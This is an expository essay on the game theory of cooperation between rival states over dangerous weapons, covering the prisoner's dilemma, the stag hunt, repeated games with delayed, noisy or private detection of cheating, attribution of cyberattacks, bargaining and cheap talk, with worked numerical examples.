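# Cooperation between rival states on dangerous technologies when defection is hard to detect

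## Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

Some technologies are so dangerous that rival states would all be safer if none had them. Nuclear and biological weapons are the familiar examples, and governments now have similar worries about offensive software and advanced artificial intelligence. No world government can enforce a promise to hold back, and a state that keeps its promise while its rival continues in secret may be left vulnerable to that rival. Research on this problem draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the record of agreements between states that distrusted each other. Here, restraint means not building, testing or deploying a technology, as agreed or expected. Defection means advancing the technology, openly or in secret, while the rival expects restraint.

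Failing to limit arms is expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 per cent of world production. They find arming puzzling for the same reason as war, because two states could in principle negotiate the settlement that an arms race would produce and save the money. Yet states have mostly armed without agreed limits.

### Cooperation between potential enemies

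The idea that enemies might cooperate over the weapons they point at each other took hold only around 1960. Before that, the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, most people in American politics treated disarmament and military policy as separate, if not opposed, subjects, and anyone who spoke of common interests with Moscow risked sounding soft on Communism. The economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who studied nuclear strategy, broke with this view in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined the essential feature of arms control as the recognition of a common interest and of the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". Jervis notes that this was a bold claim because it located the common interest in military affairs, where most people saw the sharpest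 conflict.

Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. As Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) points out, they counted not only treaties but also unilateral steps and tacit understandings as arms control. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) cites the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, in which Washington and Moscow made informal commitments, as one of the best-known examples of this informal approach. Arms control does not have to mean disarmament, since two states might even agree to have more of some weapon if that made war less likely.

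### The game in a single play

Suppose two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or advance. A state's payoff is C = 3 when both hold back, T = 5 when it advances and the rival holds back, R = 1 when both race, and S = 0 when it holds back and the rival advances. In each cell of the table, State A's payoff comes first.

| | State B holds back | State B advances |
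|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A advances** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by advancing and 3 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by advancing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and advances too, so each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have gotten if both had held back. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

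This result does not depend on secrecy. A state that could see everything in its rival's laboratories would still advance, because there is no later round in which either could respond to the other's choice.

Officials have sometimes reasoned this way. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum's author therefore favoured building the railway, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is the top left cell of the table.

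### When trust would be enough

The stag hunt may be a better starting point than the bleaker prisoner's dilemma. In this story, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, a group of hunters will catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. If any one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. But each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody gains by leaving if the others stay.

In payoff terms, C and T change places, so let C = 5 and T = 3, with R and S as before. Each state now does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual advance are both equilibria. Which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability x, holding back is worth 5x on average and advancing is worth 3x + (1 − x), so holding back is better whenever x is above one third.

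That condition can be harder to meet than it sounds, because doubt can reinforce itself. A hunter who voices a suspicion gives the others a reason to suspect him. Governments face a further difficulty because they cannot bind their successors.

Verification means the procedures, agreed or unilateral, for judging whether a state is keeping to an agreement. Its effect is very different in the two games. In a stag hunt, a state with good evidence that its rival is holding back will hold back too, because once reassured it has no wish to advance. In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, a state with the same evidence learns only that it can get a payoff of 5 by advancing.

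It may be hard to tell which game two states are in. If both would rather fall behind than race (R below S), they are playing Chicken, not the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, and each tries to convince the other that it will not give way. The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. This argument has some merit, because governments have to estimate their own payoffs, and officials in the same government can disagree about them.

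The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was a disagreement of that kind, about S. As Jervis describes them, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

### The security dilemma

Jervis holds that the fear of a very low S drives much of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. When Germany began to build a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory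 could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet did threaten Britain, but the British fleet had long threatened German trade and colonies, whether or not Britain meant it to.

In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset its rival's new weapons with a smaller addition of its own, the rival responds with a still smaller one, and the buildup tapers off. If attacking is easier, it is too dangerous to wait for clear evidence that the other side is arming, so a state reacts to ambiguous evidence. When defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

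A state that could survive being cheated need not defect out of fear alone, because it can let its rival move first and see what happens before deciding.

### What repetition changes

Rival states usually deal with each other year after year, so a state that defects today faces the other's response later. How much that response matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth relative to the same payoff today. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

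Consider a trigger strategy: hold back until there is evidence of defection, then race, for a set time or for ever. Take the version in which the punishment lasts for ever, and assume for the moment that each state sees exactly what the other did at the end of every period. If both follow the strategy, each receives C in every period, and the discounted total is

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A state that defects receives T once and R in every period afterwards:

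T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ).

Restraint is worth keeping up if C/(1 − δ) is at least T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the arrangement collapses.

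The threat of a race is credible because neither side gains by stopping alone once both are racing. It is also the harshest threat available, since a state can always secure at least R for itself by racing. Policy might lower the threshold by reducing the temptation T, raising the value of mutual restraint C or making an open race R more painful. Jervis adds that states can split one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single act of cheating gains little compared with the value of continued cooperation.

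S does not appear in the formula, which is odd given how much weight Jervis puts on it. It is absent because the calculation assumes that the rival is following the trigger strategy. Suppose instead that a state with δ = 0.9 is unsure whether its rival will follow that strategy or race from the start, and must choose between the same two options. With S = 0, the trigger strategy is the better choice if the chance that the rival has also chosen it is above about 6 per cent. If S is −20, because showing restraint for one period while the rival races does terrible damage, the threshold rises to about 57 per cent. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, as Jervis also observes, and a low S makes the first step of trust much harder.

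The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. For any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minimum the other can hold it to (1 in the table), some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields those payoffs if both players are patient enough.

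Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium between patient states, with a payoff of 3 each. So can a lopsided arrangement in which B tolerates an open advance by A in every tenth period, giving A an average of roughly 3.2 and B roughly 2.7. Permanent racing also remains an equilibrium however patient the states are, because neither gains by holding back against a rival that will race regardless. The theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible between patient rivals but gives no reason to expect it.

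Cooperation can also break down if both sides know which period is the last. Neither can punish a defection in that period, so both defect. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people still often cooperate in long but finite games, and show that a small doubt about whether the other player is strictly rational can be enough to support cooperation.

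### Four ways to miss a defection

All of this assumes that each state sees what the other did. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare. A state can reveal its conduct by admitting the other side's inspectors, although what they learn may also help that side in a war. Some weapons are also hard to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit the building of capital ships, the largest warships, because they could reliably check compliance through ordinary espionage.

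Defection with other technologies can escape a timely response in several ways. It may go unseen. A state can grow a pathogen for a biological weapon in a modest laboratory with no features a satellite could identify. If the rival never gets evidence, it never retaliates, and the cheating state collects 5 in every period instead of once, which is better than the 3 per period from restraint no matter how patient the state is.

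A state may also detect defection too late to respond effectively. Scientists can design a hydrogen bomb indoors, and distant instruments will pick up the test explosion, but by then the design works. To be useful, detection must come within the response window, the time between the start of a secret advance and the moment when a reply can no longer restore the other state's position. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the cheating state invests in secret and hopes to escape detection until the weapon is ready, when everyone will learn of it.

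Sometimes a state can see its rival's activity but cannot tell what it is for. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can, with more passes, enrich it for bombs. The technology is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Closer monitoring helps less in such cases, and there is also a danger that a state will misread the evidence and punish a rival that kept its word. Such noisy signals considerably change the mathematics of the trigger strategy.

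Malicious software can do obvious damage without revealing who launched it. A government whose power grid fails after an intrusion may suspect its main rival, a third state or a criminal gang, and a threat to retaliate deters little if the victim cannot identify the attacker. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, lists problems of control among the sources of uncertainty between rivals, alongside deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation. Control is a particular worry with software because a small unit can launch an attack without orders. Its government may then deny the attack in good faith, but the victim will be unable to tell that denial from a lie.

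## Repeated games when defection is seen late, by chance or not at all

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 and defection only 14 if each state immediately sees what the other has done. Slow or unreliable monitoring narrows this wide margin, and a little algebra shows how quickly.

### Late detection

Suppose that a state always discovers its rival's secret advance, but only after L periods. The cheating state collects T in each of those periods and R in every period afterwards, so defection is worth

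T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L R/(1 − δ).

Restraint is worth C/(1 − δ), as before. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives the condition C ≥ T − δ^L(T − R), or

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, L can be at most 6. If detection takes six periods, defection is worth 28.7, slightly less than the 30 from restraint. If it takes seven, defection is worth 30.9, so restraint is no longer the better choice.

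The limit depends heavily on the temptation, T. If T were 9, the right-hand side would be 0.75 and L could be at most 2. With periods of a year, that would leave two years to uncover a weapons programme instead of six. The formula also assumes that a cheat falls back to R as soon as the other side responds, so the lead it has built up is worth nothing. That assumption fails for a technology in which one hidden advance can decide the contest.

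### Detection by chance

More often, a state cannot count on discovery by any particular date. Let q be the detection probability, the chance per period that monitoring reports cheating when one side cheats, and assume for now that there are no false reports. It is enough to check whether a single period of cheating pays, because a state that has escaped notice faces the same choice again in the next period. Cheating once gains T − C. With probability q it also costs C − R in every later period, a loss worth δ(C − R)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint therefore holds if

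q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C)/(δ(C − R)).

With the usual numbers this is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11.

At that value of q, cheating goes undetected for nine periods on average, yet a fixed delay of seven was already too long. A state that knows it has seven safe periods can count on the gains from all of them, whereas one that faces a small risk in every period may lose everything after the first. Because later gains are discounted, early discovery reduces the expected value of cheating by more than late discovery increases it. So a monitor that might detect cheating at any time can deter better than one that is sure to detect it after a known delay, even if the second is quicker on average.

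### False alarms

Monitoring can also produce false alarms, as when analysts mistake a small earthquake for an underground nuclear test. Suppose the probability of a false alarm in each period, p, is 0.05. Suppose too that monitoring is public, so both states see the same signal, and that they race for ever after the first alarm.

Two states that never cheat can no longer expect 3 in every period. Let v be their average payoff, which is the discounted total multiplied by (1 − δ). Each gets C now. Afterwards the arrangement survives with probability 0.95 and gives way to permanent racing with probability 0.05:

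v = (1 − δ)C + δ[(1 − p)v + pR] = 0.3 + 0.9(0.95v + 0.05).

Solving this gives v ≈ 2.38. The arrangement lasts twenty periods on average, but it will more likely than not break down within the first fourteen.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. Cheating now raises the chance of a race only from p to q, and the state that cheats has less to lose, because the arrangement might have broken down anyway. The condition for restraint becomes

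δ(q − p)(v − R) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C).

This requires q − p to be at least 0.2/(0.9 × 1.38), or about 0.16. With a false-alarm rate p of one in twenty, the detection probability q must be at least 0.21, almost double what the states would need without false alarms.

If detection is better than that, permanent punishment is needlessly harsh. Suppose q = 0.5, and let the states race for N periods after an alarm and then go back to holding back. An alarm now costs each of them (1 − δ^N)(v − R) instead of the whole of v − R. The average payoff satisfies

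v − R = (1 − δ)(C − R)/[1 − δ + δp(1 − δ^N)],

and cheating does not pay if δ(q − p)(1 − δ^N)(v − R) is at least (1 − δ)(T − C), which is 0.2.

| Race after an alarm | Average payoff without cheating | Expected loss from cheating (must be at least 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 2.78 | 0.196 |
| 4 periods | 2.73 | 0.241 |
| For ever | 2.38 | 0.559 |

Three periods are not quite enough. Four are, and they raise the average payoff from 2.38 to 2.73.

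Under this arrangement, neither state cheats and each knows that the other has no reason to, so when the alarm sounds, both can be sure that it is false. They must still race for four periods, because if they excused alarms they believed to be false, they would excuse every alarm and cheating would go unpunished. The arrangement is vulnerable because both states would gain from agreeing to skip the race once the alarm has sounded. If they expect to do so, the threat of a race no longer deters cheating.

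How much must honest rivals pay? Let D be the total cost to each state of whatever follows an alarm. Cheating does not pay if (q − p)D is at least T − C. States that never cheat still incur D with probability p in every period, so their average loss is at least

p(T − C)/(q − p) = (0.05 × 2)/0.45 ≈ 0.22,

which leaves them with 2.78 at most. The discount factor does not appear here, so patience cannot reduce the loss, but better signals can. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut it to 0.12, while lowering p from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut it to 0.04. For states that intend to keep their word, false alarms are in this example the more expensive fault.

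### Price wars and the timing of information

This logic comes from the study of cartels. A firm that has agreed to limit its output can see the market price but not how much the other members are selling. If the price falls, a member may have cheated or customers may be buying less. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in this position. When the price drops below a trigger level, the firms compete for a set time and then return to their quotas. Price wars therefore break out even though no firm has cheated.

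The two-choice game leaves out a useful option, which is to agree on a less demanding limit. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) derives the best trigger price and length of punishment for a cartel, and finds that the cartel's best output is generally above the level that would maximise joint profits. This best output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes noisier. A looser quota leaves each firm less to gain by exceeding it. By analogy, rivals with poor monitoring might do better to agree on a generous ceiling than on a ban.

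Faster information can make cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) distinguished the effects of a lower interest rate (in effect a higher δ), shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, the three changes are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes always narrow it when the rate is already low.

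A variation on the example shows why. Suppose the states receive reports only every second period, and race only if the reports for both periods show cheating. The chance of a false alarm falls to 0.05², or 0.0025. A state that cheats in one of the two periods raises the chance of a race to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, ten times as high, the same ratio as before. Because alarms are so rare, the punishment has to be much heavier. But the states now bear the expected loss from deterrence once every two periods instead of every period, so their minimum loss falls from 0.22 to about 0.11. Only very patient states can do this, because even permanent racing is a heavy enough punishment only if δ is about 0.98 or more.

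Delay is only harmful when the evidence is conclusive, but it has some value when the evidence is noisy because it allows time to build up a record. Neither result accounts for the possibility that the rival completes a weapon while reports accumulate.

### Signals that show who cheated

The minimum loss of 0.22 arises because an alarm hurts both states alike. There is little alternative to this if the signal shows only that somebody cheated, as with a detector that registers a nuclear explosion but cannot locate it. If the evidence points to State A, A can instead hold back for a while as B advances, and it will accept this if the alternative is a race. This reduces the pair's combined payoff by less. In the table, a race cuts that payoff from 6 to 2 per period, but one-sided restraint cuts it only to 5, because most of what A loses goes to B.

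In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin used this idea to prove a folk theorem for games with noisy public signals. If the signals let players distinguish statistically between one player's deviation and another's, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation. Patience cannot reduce the loss from mutual punishment, but it can remove almost all of the loss when the punishment is a transfer.

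How patient they must be depends on how informative the signals are. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that holds in any equilibrium:

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probability of each signal. Payoff variance matters because rewards and punishments work only by making payoffs vary. For the simple alarm, detectability is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). With p = 0.05, it is about 4.3 when q = 0.5 but only 0.05 when q = 0.1, 81 times smaller. Keeping the same limit would require raising δ from 0.9 to about 0.9986, so that δ/(1 − δ) rises from 9 to 729.

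The limit applies whether signals are public or private, even if a neutral mediator collects them all and privately advises each player what to do. An international agency that pooled both sides' intelligence might help them coordinate, but it could not get past the limit set by the quality of the evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that, with public signals, very patient players can achieve roughly what the limit allows when monitoring is poor.

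### When each side has its own evidence

When rivals depend on their own satellites, intercepts and spies, their monitoring is private. Each sees its own signal and does not know what the other has seen. This causes a problem that has little to do with how accurate the signals are.

Suppose both states have been following the permanent trigger strategy, and A's private alarm sounds. A believes that B has been holding back, so it puts the alarm down to error. If the two sets of sensors make their errors independently, the chance that B had a false alarm in the same period is only 5 per cent, so B will probably continue to hold back. If A now races, B will soon notice, and A will have started the race it wanted to avoid. With a public alarm, A raced because it knew that B was about to race too. Here A has the same reasons for restraint as before the alarm, so it ignores the alarm. B can follow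 the same reasoning and conclude that it can cheat safely.

The problem is milder when both sides nearly always see the same signals. Strategies that depend only on the last few signals can survive, because if the two sides' recent records differ, they will soon agree again. A permanent trigger may not survive, since a single signal that only one side noticed can leave them permanently at odds.

When the evidence is fully private, theorists had to find different strategies. Tadashi Sekiguchi made the first advance in 1997. In 2002 Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, and separately Michele Piccione, proved folk theorems for the prisoner's dilemma using strategies that don't require a player to guess what the other has seen. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) generalised the method. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy remains optimal after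 every private history, whatever that player believes about the signals its opponent has received.

The example can show how this works. Keep q = 0.5 and p = 0.05, but give each state its own alarm, and let both follow the same rule:

- A state that is holding back starts to advance with probability 0.74 if its alarm sounds, and otherwise continues to hold back.
- A state that is advancing returns to restraint with probability 0.37 if its alarm stays silent, and otherwise continues to advance.

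Under this rule, A can expect an average payoff of 2.78 if B is currently holding back and 2.11 if B is advancing. The discounted sum of this difference over future periods is 6. If B is holding back, A gains 2 by advancing for one period, but this raises the chance that B switches to advancing by 0.45 × 0.74, or one third. A's expected future payoff therefore falls by a third of 6, or 2. If B is advancing, A gains 1 by advancing too, but this lowers the chance that B resumes holding back by one sixth, so A's expected future payoff falls by 1. A is indifferent in both cases, so it does not matter that A cannot tell which one it is in. Each state gets 2.78, as much as it could get from a public alarm that punished both.

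That indifference also makes the solution fragile, because A gains nothing by following the rule, while B's restraint depends on A keeping to the exact probabilities. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that these equilibria do not withstand small changes in how potential opponents behave, and that essentially none of them is evolutionarily stable. The criticism is serious because Heller elsewhere calls this the most commonly used equilibrium in the literature on private monitoring. Ely and colleagues found that the method also cannot deliver a full folk theorem in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even as the noise vanishes.

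The right probabilities also depend on δ. At δ = 0.95, a state would have to answer an alarm with probability 0.35, not 0.74. Governments can only estimate how much their rivals care about the future, which may change with a new leader. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines strategies that remain in equilibrium for every sufficiently high discount factor. This requirement makes it hard to get players to randomise. Randomising matters more as monitoring worsens from perfect to public to private, so the requirement also rules out relatively more of the possible outcomes.

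*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) gives the most general positive result for two players. It proves the folk theorem for almost all two-player games with private monitoring, without communication, provided that each player can receive enough different signals. The earlier *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) allowed the players to exchange costless messages. Like other folk theorems, both results apply only when the players' discount factors are close enough to 1. They show that private evidence does not make restraint impossible in principle, but they do not show that two governments with a discount factor of 0.9 could find the necessary strategies or trust each other to follow them.

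### Attacks of uncertain origin

With more than two states, the victim of a hostile act may not know whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender who faces several potential attackers, with cyberwarfare as the main application. At most one of them has an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a noisy signal and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The model includes misidentification, in which the defender blames the wrong attacker, in addition to false alarms and missed attacks.

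All three errors have occurred. In 1998 American investigators at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the activity was a test that the party's Michigan branch had commissioned.

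In the model, a defender who retaliates receives y if the target is guilty and y − 1 if it is innocent, so she retaliates only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 1 − y. Suppose y = 0.6, so that she needs to be 40 per cent sure, and her signal reveals an attack but cannot distinguish between two suspects. If both are equally likely to attack, each has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty and she retaliates against both. If the first becomes twice as likely to attack as the second, the probability that the second is guilty falls to a third. She no longer retaliates against the second, which gives it more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues show that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others also attack more because suspicion shifts away from them. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence used North Korea as cover in this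 way at the 2018 Winter Olympics, by routing an attack through North Korean internet addresses.

Better attribution does not always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms does, and so does missing attacks that would otherwise be blamed on the wrong suspect, but insisting on too much certainty can weaken it. Suppose the defender in the example, who has two equally likely suspects, acquires a test that can identify only the first. The test confirms the first suspect's guilt in 40 per cent of that suspect's attacks and otherwise shows nothing. When it shows nothing, the probability that the first suspect is guilty falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, which is below her threshold for retaliation, so she retaliates only against the second. Before anyone adjusts to the change, she therefore punishes the first suspect for only 40 per cent of its attacks, when she used to punish it for all of them.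 The second suspect gains no new reason to hold back, because she already punished all of its attacks.

This defender retaliates only if she believes the target is guilty, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's cartel carry out the punishment even though they know that nobody cheated. She can hold that belief only because some attackers do attack, so deterrence in this model is never complete. It would improve if she could commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. Even then, she may do better to respond less aggressively when the origin of an attack is especially ambiguous, and to direct her threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who need not be the most aggressive.

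### Bargaining over what to enforce

So far the terms of restraint have been fixed, but in practice states must first agree on who gives up what. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it.

His condition for enforcement is the delay formula above in continuous time, except that C depends on the terms of the deal and the condition must hold for both states. Lopsided deals are therefore harder to enforce. If the terms give one side 3.5 per period and the other 2.5, the second side's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and detection can take at most four periods instead of six. A state that would suffer badly from a race will accept worse terms, because its R is lower.

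The bargaining stage is a war of attrition. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers, although having no agreement harms both, until one gives in. Greater patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also leads states to hold out longer, because they value the future benefits of the better deal more and mind waiting less. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and the states discount the future at 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take an average of one year to agree. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, the same formula gives an average of ten years.

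The states lose about 9 per cent of what an agreement is worth to them in both cases, even though patient states wait longer, because they mind each year of delay less. The delay matters more to anyone exposed to a steady risk of war or accident while the race goes on. The result also depends on there being only two possible deals. If states can propose any compromise and each knows what the other stands to lose, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, long standoffs can return, because holding out is a way of showing strength.

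In Fearon's model, states that expect cheating to go unseen have no reason to bargain seriously, so serious negotiations take place mainly where monitoring looks feasible. Anyone who studies only those negotiations will find much haggling and little fear of cheating, and may conclude that cheating was never the main obstacle. Fearon notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could easily detect. The missile talks that led to their 1972 agreements became possible once satellites could count launchers. The 1972 treaty called such methods "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, which need no help from the other side. The main difficulty in those talks was deciding which missiles to count and who would concede.

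The 1950s are harder to interpret. Moscow refused on-site inspections, and Washington argued that it could not enforce an agreement without them. But the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon instead sees a war of attrition. He cites a June 1955 memorandum in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. If either is right, better monitoring alone would probably not have brought Washington to an agreement in 1955.

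## What communication and shared norms can add

Except in Fearon's bargaining model, the states described so far have only watched each other. Real rivals also talk, which can help them settle which of several equilibria to play, reveal what each government wants, and compare what their sensors and spies have found. All of this may be cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and do not directly change anyone's payoffs. Even a treaty is cheap talk if no authority can enforce it.

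### Promises to hold back

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use two tests to judge whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker will want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back fails both tests. If the rival believes the promise, the state gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it, and the state wants to be believed whether or not it plans to keep the promise. A rival that believed the promise would still advance.

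Talk is more likely to help in the stag hunt, with C = 5, T = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. If a state promises restraint and its rival believes it and holds back, the state gets 5 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. In 1990, however, the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the promise is not self-signalling. A state that plans to advance gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival advances, so it would also promise restraint. The promise therefore conveys no information about the state's plans and should not affect what the rival does.

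The objection does not apply to some stag hunts. If T were below R, a state that planned to advance would want its rival to advance too, and would have no reason to lie. But a state nearly always prefers an unarmed rival, so Aumann's case is the relevant one for weapons.

Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help states cooperate. There is good reason to agree, since a state in a stag hunt plans to advance only because it expects its rival to. If its promise to hold back persuades the rival, it no longer has a reason to advance. Aumann's objection matters most when a state doubts that its rival will believe the promise. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested Aumann's argument experimentally in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* and found agreements more fragile under payoffs like his.

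In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one state can propose that both adopt a trigger strategy. If its discount factor δ is 0.9, the proposal is self-committing, because the state gains more by keeping to it than by cheating. But an impatient government with δ = 0.3 would make the same proposal, since cheating a trusting rival is worth 5.4 to it and an open race only 1.4. The rival therefore learns which equilibrium is being proposed, but cannot tell from the proposal whether the other state is patient enough to stay in it.

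Talk also works less well when the two sides prefer different equilibria. If each announces the arrangement that favours itself, the announcements don't settle which one they will follow. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's showing that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can always give in. That minimum may be low in a repeated arms race, where the other side's favourite equilibrium may be very lopsided.

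### How a small fear becomes a certain race

Promises matter more when governments are unsure what their rivals want. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two states that decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A state that builds loses c, whatever its rival does, and gains µ if its rival does not build. A state that does not build loses d if its rival builds. In the earlier notation, C = 0, T = µ − c, R = −c and S = −d.

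Each government knows its own c but not its rival's. The cost can be political or moral as well as financial, so it varies from one leader to another. The model treats the two sides' costs as independent. The loss d exceeds every possible cost, so any government would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. A government with c above µ would most like neither side to build. One with c below µ builds whatever its rival does, but such governments are rare.

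Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 1, with µ = 0.05 and d = 1.5. Then 5 per cent of governments always build. A government that expects its rival to build with probability p will build too if

c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd.

At p = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 0.12, so 12 per cent of governments build. But every government can work this out, and at p = 0.12 the share rises to 23 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 38, 60, 92 and finally 100 per cent. Both states are certain to build, although there is a 90 per cent chance that neither would want the weapon if the other went without. Jervis attributed such spirals partly to statesmen's failure to understand them, but this one spreads because both governments understand it perfectly.

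Whether the fear spreads to everyone depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less, the condition is

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c.

Under this condition, a government will always build if it expects every government with a lower cost to build. The condition holds when costs are evenly distributed, and a race is then certain even if only one government in 400 always builds. The condition fails if low-cost governments are sufficiently rare. With F(c) = c² and µ still 0.05, one government in 400 always builds, but there is an equilibrium in which only about three in 1,000 build. The condition also fails if each side already has a good idea of the other's cost. A race is certain only when both sides are in doubt, so making one government's preferences plain to everyone could be enough to make it avoidable.

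### What doves and hawks reveal

Now let each government first announce that it is a dove or a hawk. It might seem that the aggressive ones would say "hawk" and the others "dove". But an aggressive government gains nothing by warning its rival to arm, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race would remain certain under any simple split of this kind. Their solution separates the governments in the middle:

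- Governments with the lowest costs say "dove" and build anyway.
- Governments with somewhat higher costs say "hawk". They hold back if the rival also says "hawk" and build if it says "dove".
- The rest say "dove". They hold back if the rival also says "dove" and build if it says "hawk".

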